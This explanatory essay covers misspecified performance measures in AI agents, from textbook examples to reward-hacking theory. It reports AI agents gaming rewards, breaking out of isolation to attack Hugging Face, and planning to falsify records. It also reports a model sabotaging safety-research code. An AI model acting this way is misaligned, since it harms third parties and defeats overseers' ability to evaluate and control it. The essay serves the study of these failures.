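# How a wrong performance measure makes an agent's permitted behaviour surprising or harmful

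## Agents, performance measures and models

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its designers judge it by a performance measure, a function that scores how well things went. Many agents also contain a version of that measure, or learn from one in training, and choose the action they predict will score best. This works only to the extent that the score reflects what the designers want. When it doesn't, an agent can use only the actions its designers gave it, calculate correctly, and still produce a result that surprises or harms them. Researchers in AI safety study this problem with tools from decision theory and control theory, and most of the basic vocabulary comes from one textbook.

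### Agents and their models

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A robot does this with cameras and motors, and a program does it with input and output. Even a clock counts, as a degenerate agent that moves its hands without observing anything. Calling something an agent therefore doesn't imply that it is conscious or has intentions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, stress that the term has a different meaning in law, where an agent is someone who consents to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. In computer science, an agent is a tool.

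The environment is the part of the world that the agent observes and affects. The action set contains the actions the agent can take, as its designers describe them. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action after each history of observations. Designers could in principle write any policy as a table with one row per history, but Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for an agent that only plays chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Designers therefore write a compact program that computes each action as needed.

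Many such programs rely on a model, the agent's description of how actions change the world and what it will observe. A model can be wrong even when the aim is fine. Russell and Norvig give the example of the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and makes the movements of plugging the nest without it. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball will still be there, and the beetle never checks it.

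### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory describes the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The probability of each new state depends only on the present state and the action, however the world got there; this is what "Markov" means. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. With γ at 1 there is no discount, which is workable for tasks that end. In one line:

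M = (S, A, T, R, γ), return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the transition probabilities, and R is the reward function. R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. T describes how the environment really behaves, and the agent's model is its estimate of T. In the basic MDP, the agent can also see the full current state, which many real agents cannot do.

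A reward function expresses a performance measure as rewards for individual steps, and the sizes of those rewards affect which behaviour scores best. Braun's university lectures, *Automated Planning and Acting*, use the example of a robot on a small grid where each move has a reward of −0.04, one cell gives +1 and another gives −1. Without discounting, a five-move route to the good cell has a return of 0.8. If the reward for each move were −2 instead, a robot one move from the bad cell and four from the good one would do better to step into the bad cell, for a return of −3, than to walk to the good one, for −7. It would do so even though the designers still prefer the good cell and the reward function still ranks it above the bad one.

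### Where the measure sits

An agent need not contain its own performance measure. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian define a utility function on whole histories of environment states and place it outside both the agent and its environment. This function defines the problem the designer has to solve. The value of an agent is the utility of the history it brings about, or the average over several environments if the designer does not know which one the agent will meet. Some designs represent the utility function explicitly, but a calculator's square-root function does its job well with no representation of what counts as a good answer.

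The performance measure should sit outside the agent, because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself. People do this when they decide they never wanted a prize they failed to win. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* therefore says that the measure should score states of the environment, not the agent's opinion of its own performance.

R can refer to two different functions. The intended measure, R\*, is the score that would reflect what the designers want. The specified measure, R̂, is the score they actually give the agent or train it on. Russell and Subramanian need only one function because their utility function is correct by definition. Real designers have to write a measure down, and it can differ from the one they intend. The loss measures the harm from this difference as how much worse a policy does on R\* than the best available policy would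 have done.

### Rational relative to what

The textbook calls an agent rational if, after every possible history of observations, it selects the action with the highest expected score, given those observations and any knowledge its designers built in. Whether an agent's behaviour is rational therefore depends on the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions available to it and what it has observed so far. If any of these changes, the same behaviour may no longer be rational.

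*Intelligent Agents* uses a toy example to show that how good a policy is depends on the performance measure. A vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares, either of which may be dirty. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Suppose the measure awards one point per clean square at each of 1,000 steps, and clean squares stay clean. No other policy then has a higher expected score. If the measure also subtracts a point for every move, the same policy is poor, because the cleaner keeps moving after both squares are clean and earns one point a step, when standing still would earn two. If clean squares can get dirty again, standing still is wrong too, and the agent should check for dirt from time to time.

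The definition also separates a bad decision from a bad outcome. In the textbook's example, a man crosses an empty Paris street to greet a friend and is crushed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. His decision to cross was rational, even though the outcome was bad. Crossing a busy road without looking would be irrational, because looking is an available action and a rational agent would have taken it first.

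Real agents fall short of this standard because choosing takes time. Russell and Subramanian conclude that no program can play chess with perfect rationality on an ordinary personal computer under tournament rules. A program that searched until it found the best move would run out of time and lose. They propose a weaker standard, bounded optimality, which a program meets if it is the best one the given machine can run.

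So a disappointing result may come from bad luck, a poor model or too little computation, even when the performance measure is correct. Engineers can improve the model with better sensors and more data, and increase computation with faster hardware. These changes don't correct a wrong performance measure R̂, and they make the agent better at maximising it.

### The standard model and King Midas

The textbook's fourth edition uses the term "standard model" for the usual arrangement, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine maximises it. Desai and Riedl report that this model rests on the assumption that programmers can give the machine a "fully specified objective". Braun, whose lecture on the subject follows a talk by Stuart Russell, notes that control theory, statistics, operations research and economics also work this way.

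Russell's objection is named after King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food. The objection is that people cannot specify the reward correctly, and that the smarter the machine, the worse the outcome. A machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its own objectives, but it benefits people to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve their objectives. The standard model therefore secures the benefit only when the machine's objectives agree with people's.

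How often a performance measure agrees with what the designers want depends a good deal on the task. Russell and Norvig use the example of an automated taxi, and the later edition lists safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit among the qualities its designers would want. Some of these conflict, so somebody has to decide how much speed is worth how much safety. Desai and Riedl observe that a car that never leaves the garage is perfectly safe. In chess, "win the game" is a complete objective only if the program can do nothing more than see the board and move the pieces. If it could take other kinds of action, winning might also involve distracting the opponent or grabbing extra computing power.

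The warning is much older than the standard model's name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered machines that learn military policy from war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what people really want for their country, such a machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. He concluded that before people start such a machine, they should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

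Wiener was writing about machines that we cannot efficiently interfere with once we have started them, because they act too fast and irrevocably. People who quote him tend to leave out this condition. If a factory owner sets a wrong measure but counts the stock every Friday, he discovers the mistake within a week. On this view, great harm requires both a wrong measure and a failure to correct it in time. In the Midas argument, the main factor is instead the machine's ability. The two views are compatible, since a more capable machine may also leave less time to intervene, but they suggest different remedies.

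### The vacuum cleaner that earns points for dirt

The textbook's example of a wrong measure is again a vacuum cleaner, scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig warn that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected on the floor and cleans it up again. Neither edition gives figures, but a small example is easy to work through.

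A cleaning agent has 12 steps and starts with 3 units of dirt on the floor. At each step it can suck up one unit, dump everything in its bag back onto the floor, or wait. The specified measure R̂ gives one point per unit collected, while the intended measure R\* gives one point for each step that ends with a clean floor. Neither measure discounts later points. This is a tiny MDP whose state is the amount of dirt on the floor, with the rest in the bag, and every action is deterministic. The agent's model is perfect, so model error cannot cause anything that goes wrong.

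| Plan | Units collected (R̂) | Steps ending clean (R\*) | Floor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suck 3, then wait | 3 | 10 | Clean |
| Suck 3, dump, suck 3, dump, suck 3, wait | 9 | 4 | Clean |
| Suck 3, dump, suck 3, dump, suck 3, dump | 9 | 3 | Dirty |

The agent can collect at most 9 units. With one dump it can pick up only 6, and with two it can pick up 9, in 11 steps. A third dump leaves 9 steps for sucking, so it gains nothing, and a fourth leaves 8. On the intended measure the best possible score is 10, because the floor cannot be clean before the end of the third step. The loss is therefore 6 for the second plan in the table and 7 for the third. Researchers use the term reward hacking for a high score on R̂ combined with a poor score on R\*.

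The second and third plans differ only in the last step, and R̂ gives them the same score. An agent that maximises R̂ has no reason to prefer the one that ends with a clean floor, so the outcome depends on how its program breaks ties. Discounting would not help, since both plans collect the same units at the same times. The agent can also collect 9 units with worse plans. If it sucks up 3 units, dumps them, and then works in rounds of 2 with a dump between rounds, the floor is clean at the end of only one step in twelve.

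The same cleaner can test the claim that smarter machines bring worse outcomes. An agent that looks one step ahead, and waits when no action would raise its score immediately, collects the 3 units and leaves the floor clean for 10 steps. An agent that plans the whole shift discovers that dumping lets it score more later, and the clean steps fall to 4 or fewer. The ranking reverses when both agents are scored on R\*. No single suck produces a clean floor, so the short-sighted agent waits for all 12 steps and scores 0, while the planner cleans up and scores 10. Greater ability did harm in the first case because of the measure the agent was given, so the claim should be read as a warning about wrong measures rather than a law about intelligence.

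The comparison also suggests why a sensible designer might reward an agent for the dirt it collects. That measure rewards useful work from the first step, and a weak agent can act on it. It is also easier to apply, because, as Russell and Norvig point out, weighing dirt takes less effort than determining how clean a floor is. The later edition nevertheless advises designers to base the measure on what they want in the environment rather than on how they think the agent should behave. Rewarding a clean floor follows that advice and removes the incentive to dump dirt. But two cleaners can still achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by working hard and then taking long breaks. The textbook leaves the question of which is better as an exercise for the reader.

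## What it means for an agent to act only within what it was given

The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to collect it again does its damage with ordinary cleaning actions, a correct model and correct arithmetic. People who warn about AI often generalise from such cases. An agent, they argue, works only with what its designers gave it, so harm comes from the designers' mistakes and requires no ill will in the machine. The argument has three premises:

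1. The agent can choose only from its action set.
2. It foresees consequences only through its model.
3. It ranks those consequences only by the specified measure R̂.

The conclusion is that nothing else affects the agent's choice, so it can do harm without malice or any goal of its own. The vacuum cleaner example is enough to show that harm is possible without malice. The claim that nothing else affects the choice is stronger, because it covers every decision the agent makes and would be false if anything else influenced even one of them.

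### A planner that fits the argument

One kind of program satisfies all three premises by construction. A planner contains a list of actions A, a model T̂ of what each action does, and a function R̂ that scores the results. It goes through the courses of action open to it, uses T̂ to predict where each one leads, adds up the discounted scores, and takes the first step of the best one:

chosen action = the a in A that maximises E[R̂₀ + γR̂₁ + γ²R̂₂ + …]

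The expectation E uses the probabilities in T̂ and assumes that the planner will also choose the best later actions. The intended measure R\* is not in the formula, so if the designers change their minds about what they want, the planner chooses as before until somebody edits R̂. The formula also has no term for a wish to harm anyone. A real planner also needs a rule for breaking ties and a point at which it stops searching, and either can change its choice. The designers write these too, so they are part of what the agent was given.

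Programs for chess and Go come closest to this design. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, explains that the Go program AlphaGo has a model of the game from the start and only has to work out how to play well. Even that model is incomplete, because the rules don't determine what the opponent will do. Nobody has a program of the wider world to give an agent that acts in it, so the agent has to learn what its actions do. It usually does this through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and changes so as to earn more of them.

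### Actions nobody listed

In a Markov decision process, premise 1 is true by definition, since A is the set of actions the agent can take. But designers who list "left, right, jump" have described the agent's commands, and the effects of a command depend on the machine that carries it out. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions a bug in some versions of the video game Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Every move in the sequence is on the designers' list, but the sequence could still give a capable agent direct control of its score.

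Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour reward tampering, because the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. The vacuum cleaner, by contrast, exploits a reward function that stays as the designers wrote it. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, by changing its code or the human feedback that trains it, or with the information that reaches the function. Cohen's thought experiment shows why the second kind of tampering is hard to prevent. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent, which learns to make it go up. The box is never wrong, but the agent receives whatever the camera sends. Changing the camera's picture can therefore raise the reward as effectively as improving the world.

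*Reward Tampering Problems* uses a running example in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. With one diamond and three rocks, the most it can get without tampering is 1 point per step, by pushing in only the diamond. If the agent can rewrite the reward function so that rocks add points, it can push everything into the goal area and get 4 points per step, though the function its designers intended would give −2.

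Whether a planner would do this depends on what "the specified measure" means in premise 3. It could mean the reward signal that arrives later or the function at the time of choice, and the premise needs to specify which. A planner that predicts the rewards it will receive would rewrite the function, because it expects 4 points per step from doing so. A planner that scores the predicted states with its current function would reject the same plan, which gets −2. Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which tampering is never a means to more reward, however capable the agent becomes. They wrote in 2021 that most existing agents lacked the ability for serious tampering, and expected the problem to become more common as ability grew.

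A defender of premise 1 can redefine the action set as everything the machine is physically able to bring about, which makes the premise true by definition. But no designer has ever seen a full list of those actions, and "what the agent was given" now includes every flaw its designers overlooked.

### Models nobody wrote

Many modern agents are neural networks trained to turn observations into actions, with no separate world model that an engineer could inspect. Premise 2 depends on whether such a network predicts anything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the network must contain the information needed to make predictions.

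Their theorem concerns an agent that accepts goals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of them, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Anyone who has the policy can then work out the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

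√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent faces choices between two goals and can't pursue both. A competent agent tends to choose the goal it is more likely to achieve, so each choice reveals something about the probabilities behind it, and enough choices narrow down P.

If an agent has a failure rate of 10% and a transition happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.075 when the agent can handle 101 sub-goals, and at most about 0.024 when it can handle 1,001. For a transition that happens once in a hundred times, the bound at 101 sub-goals is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without having learned how likely rare events are. The theorem also requires n to be greater than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything useful about the transition probabilities from an agent that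 pursues only immediate results, even if the agent is optimal.

This result supports part of premise 2, that a sufficiently competent agent has a predictive model even if its designers never built one. The designers didn't choose what that model covers, and it may include things they would rather the agent did not use, such as how its tests work. Richens and colleagues show that the policy determines a model, but not that the agent consults that model when it chooses, which the premise also requires.

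Defenders can answer that designers can inspect a model if they can recover it, and Richens and colleagues give algorithms for extracting it. In their experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents much less competent than the theorem assumes. It remains unclear how far these results apply to agents that see only part of a much larger world.

### Rewards that stay outside the policy

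The most serious objection is to premise 3. A planner contains R̂ and uses it at every decision, but in reinforcement learning the reward changes the policy during training, and the finished policy may contain nothing that corresponds to the reward.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward works as a schedule of reinforcement and does not describe a goal that the agent adopts. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise the rubbish, grasp it and find the bin. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button if it later learns that the button exists, because no earlier reward strengthened any computation about pressing buttons.

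Turner argues that selecting policies that earn a lot of reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything else that accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that want food and company.

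In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards whatever earned reward, without building an explicit model of the environment. The argument does not cover value iteration, which calculates how much reward is reachable from every state and produces a reward-maximising policy when its assumptions hold, or AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward. Turner also accepts that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, since reward is the one thing the tasks have in common, and that he had not analysed agents that start out as language models. Both caveats apply to many of today's agents, which are language models trained on a broad mix of tasks.

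Experiments confirm the narrower point that an agent can learn something other than what its reward specified. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent often missed it and ran on to the end. They counted these cases separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, because here it was still skilled at the game but had learned to move right instead of to seek the coin.

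This failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when R̂ is correct. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but no training level separated reaching the coin from reaching the end, so the rewards couldn't distinguish the two goals. A success rate can hide the problem unless it is compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% of a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

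There is evidence that better training can fix this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over just the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The fix depends on somebody realising which feature to vary, which is easy in CoinRun because the game has only a few.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. In one test, where it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told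 the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Similar rewards for similar behaviour had produced different policies, depending on how the training instructions framed that behaviour. The researchers had supplied the tricks and picked tasks vulnerable to them, so the study shows what such training can do but gives little idea of how often it happens by accident.

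### Whose goal is it?

The argument survives these objections if its defender revises the premises to say that the agent chooses among the actions its machine can perform, predicts their consequences with whatever model it has learned, and ranks those consequences by whatever objective its training produced. Harm still requires no malice, but the other half of the conclusion, that the agent has no goal of its own, is now in doubt. The CoinRun agent skilfully pursued a goal nobody had given it, moving right, even when this meant missing the goal its designers had rewarded.

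Whether "move right" is the agent's goal depends partly on how we describe the agent. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a definition on which a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. They object that many goals predict the same behaviour. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, and that it cannot be objective.

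That conclusion is stronger than we need to answer the safety question. Researchers moved the coin to distinguish the goal "reach the coin" from "move right", and they could test other pairs of goals in the same way. But they can only test goals they have thought of, so no finite set of tests can establish that an agent has no goal except the specified one.

### Three readings of "in bounds"

The claim that an agent stayed in bounds can mean any of three things. On the implementation reading, which is the loosest, it means that the machine was able to do what it did, so every agent is always in bounds. On the written-rules reading, the instructions must also have allowed the behaviour. On the intention reading, the designers would have approved of the behaviour if they had thought about it.

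An agent can follow its written rules and still act against the intention behind them, or break a rule and do what was intended. No rule forbids the vacuum cleaner from dumping its dirt, but its owner would object. A warehouse robot ordered never to leave the building breaks a rule if it rolls out to escape a fire, but its owner would be pleased. Designers write rules because they can't list their intentions in full, so some mismatch is normal.

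The ambiguity makes the original argument sound more reassuring than it is. "The agent can only do what it was given" is certainly true if it means that the agent can only do what its implementation allows. But people who hear it are likely to think it means that the agent will stay within the written rules or the designers' intentions, which is an empirical claim and sometimes false.

### The Hugging Face incident

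In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of them found ways to communicate and to get online, and over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

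*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

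The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The published description of ExploitGym also requires both the right flag and the right method, but OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flags, and they could have submitted them for full marks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that a second check existed, so they looked for a way to make the flags appear legitimate. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to agents searching for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits better with the fact that many of the agents already had their flag and had concluded that their task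 was impossible. OpenAI agrees that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

| Reading | Were the agents in bounds? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Yes | The isolation had flaws that OpenAI did not know about |
| Written rules | No | The instructions allowed only the specified flaw in the target program |
| Intention | No | OpenAI wanted to test separate agents inside a closed environment |

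The technical bound failed because OpenAI's description of the action set was wrong. It specified an isolated computer, but the real one had ways out. The written bound failed even though the rule was in place and many agents recognised that they were breaking it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' reasoning described the attack as out of scope and unethical, contrary to an early report in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. When agents planned to falsify their own records, the reasoning the researchers read was always about deceiving the automated scorer, never people. The incident therefore supports the claim that harm needs no malice, as long as acting "without malice" can include knowing that the action is wrong.

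It is harder to reconcile with premise 3. The agents pursued a score that OpenAI's scorer didn't compute and passed up the one it did compute. They may still have been ranking by score, but with a mistaken model. However, some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, to gather information for the others, and ranking by their own score would not recommend that. Others read the message board and declined to join in. OpenAI says that earlier training, in which its models increasingly probed their test environments and earned reward for it, may have contributed to the behaviour. It also traces part of the behaviour to training in teamwork that carried over to situations where teamwork was forbidden.

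The same records also count against part of Turner's essay. He expected that agents would rarely become motivated mainly by reward, but in these records hundreds of agents spent days reasoning about how to satisfy a scorer without doing the task. They were language models with broad training, the kind of agent he had set aside.

Agents have a particular incentive to break a written rule when they can't complete a task within it. Wijk and colleagues cite an ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. An agent given one of these programs could pass only by disobeying its instructions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

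OpenAI found in a later test that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's users get. OpenAI had left these out of the July evaluations, along with the monitoring of written reasoning that it used elsewhere. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it improved those monitors knowing what had happened. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. Wiener's condition for disaster, a machine that people cannot stop in time, was therefore only partly met. OpenAI had weeks to intervene, but those responsible for the response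 did not understand what the agents were doing.

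## How a performance measure can be wrong

OpenAI's ExploitGym scorer checked only the flag, so its specified measure R̂ left out part of what the designers wanted. Designers also make other mistakes when specifying a measure, and some do no harm until the agent has enough freedom to exploit them.

### Five kinds of error

Omissions are hard to avoid because so many things matter. *Social Impact*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a delivery robot told to be as quick as possible, which may spill coffee on the carpet or run over a cat. Nobody could list every such accident for every task. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies an agent that sets the level of lockdown in a simulated pandemic, with a reward that omits the political damage from its decisions.

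Designers may also score a stand-in that is easier to measure than what they want and usually accompanies it. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but they reward high average speed. The self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars behind them never get onto it.

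Sometimes a measure includes the right factors but gives them the wrong weights. Another agent in the same study gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The agent tends to give only slightly less insulin at each step than a sensible policy would, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

The measure can also cover too small an area or too short a period. If it covers only one room, a cleaner can score well by sweeping the dirt into the corridor. If it covers only one shift, the cleaner can burn out its motor in the last minute without lowering its score.

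Finally, designers may score conduct when they want a result. Suppose a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts to give marks for questions. Students will then ask questions for the marks, and the class may learn less because those questions take up its time. The measure that gives the vacuum cleaner points for collecting dirt has the same fault. It also uses collected dirt as a stand-in for a clean floor, so one measure can combine several of these errors.

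### Results or conduct

*Intelligent Agents* advises designers to score results rather than expected behaviour. This would have helped the teacher, but it helps less when an agent can reach the result in both good and bad ways. "No undelivered mail" describes a result in the environment, but *Social Impact* points out that a delivery robot can achieve it by putting all the mail in the rubbish. A robot that has to avoid unfulfilled tasks can hide from the people who assign them. To rule out such behaviour, designers have to describe the result more fully, which gives them more chances to leave something out.

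Sometimes the designers care how the agent gets a result. In ExploitGym, a flag obtained without the skill under test is no evidence of that skill. A performance measure can score the agent's conduct if the environment includes a record of what the agent did. But any rule of conduct then counts as a result, and the textbook's advice to measure results rather than conduct no longer excludes anything. The advice works best as a default for tasks where the designers can state the result completely and don't mind how the agent brings it about.

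### Hackable pairs

Researchers often call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. A measure that stands in for a goal tends to lose its connection with that goal once people or machines optimise the measure. For example, asking questions is a sign of learning when students ask out of curiosity, but students who get marks for asking will ask even when they aren't curious. The law is only a rule of thumb, and a designer can't use it to work out which measures are safe.

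Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, propose an exact test. Write J\*(π) for the expected return of a policy π on the intended measure, and Ĵ(π) for its expected return on the specified one. The two measures are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J\*(π) > J\*(π′)

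Two performance measures, one specified and one intended, are hackable if the agent's permitted policies include some π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the specified score and lowers the intended one. Otherwise they are unhackable. A tie on either measure doesn't count. The definition doesn't require that any agent would make the switch, because researchers can't predict which policies a training process will pass through. Whether two measures are hackable also doesn't depend on which of them is the specified one.

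Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Cleaning the attic, bedroom or kitchen is worth 1 point each to the owner. If the specified measure omits the kitchen, the specified and intended measures are still an unhackable pair, meaning that no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the specified measure but lower on the intended one. If the specified measure omits the bedroom too, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

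Wrong weights work the same way. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a measure that scores them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the measure wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (scored 2, worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (scored 1, worth 3). In this example, errors are harmless as long as the neglected details together matter no more than any one detail the measure includes.

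So far, the robot has followed definite plans. Suppose it can also toss a coin to choose between plans, and the specified measure leaves out only the kitchen. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise averages 0.5 on both measures. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the specified measure and 1 on the intended one. The specified measure now ranks the worse policy higher, so this pair of measures, which was safe with definite plans, is now hackable.

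### Why chance makes nearly every pair hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two measures can be unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them is constant, meaning that every policy has the same expected return. A constant measure gives an agent no guidance, so the only useful measure that is completely safe is one that already ranks every policy correctly. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, provided that the environment has finitely many states and actions.

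In one example, an agent can bring about one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and both measures rank them in that order.

| Option | Intended score | Specified score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Even lottery between A and C | 5 | 5 |

The specified measure ranks the even-odds lottery above B, by 5 to 3, but the intended measure ranks B above the lottery, by 6 to 5. A lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C scores 10p on both measures, so the measures disagree whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.6. This interval disappears only if the designers give B exactly 6 points, which makes the two measures the same.

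The proof for policies that can remember their past choices generalises this example. If a pair of measures is unhackable, some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. Any other policy scores the same, on each measure, as some lottery between those two. On the intended measure, B matches a lottery with a 60% chance of A, but on the specified measure it matches one with a 30% chance. A lottery with a 45% chance of A scores 4.5 on both measures, which is less than B on the intended measure and more than B on the specified one. Unhackability therefore requires the two percentages to be equal for every policy, which makes the measures equivalent.

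This argument lets the agent toss its coin once and then stick to a plan. Many agents instead choose afresh at each step, looking only at the current state. If such an agent mixes "always go left" with "always go right" in a corridor, it wanders back and forth. To cover these agents, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that expected return is linear:

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a)

The sum covers every pair of a state s and an action a. F(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each policy can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and a measure as a plane over the points. If two planes slope in different directions, there is always a direction in which one rises and the other falls. Any set of policies that extends in every direction from one of its points must therefore contain a pair that the two measures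 rank in opposite orders. The exceptions are equivalent measures, whose planes slope the same way, and a constant measure, whose plane is flat.

Considering only good policies doesn't rule out reversals, because these policies can also be adjusted slightly in any direction. Suppose an agent gets A 97% of the time and B 3% of the time. If it changes to getting A 98% of the time, B 1% and C 1%, its specified score rises from 9.79 to 9.83, but its intended score falls from 9.88 to 9.86. The theorem guarantees that such a reversal exists, though the reversal may be tiny.

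### What fewer policies allow

If the agent can choose A, B or C but can't randomise, the two measures in the example never rank two options in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite set of policies in which at least two differ in their visit counts, every measure has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They construct the partner by changing the measure gradually and stopping when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse.

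The result applies to the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, because that set is finite. But it may allow little simplification. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a designer could simplify any measure by treating some pair of policies as equal, but that treating three as equal made all four equal. Trained neural networks usually give every action some probability, so the theorem about stochastic policies applies to them.

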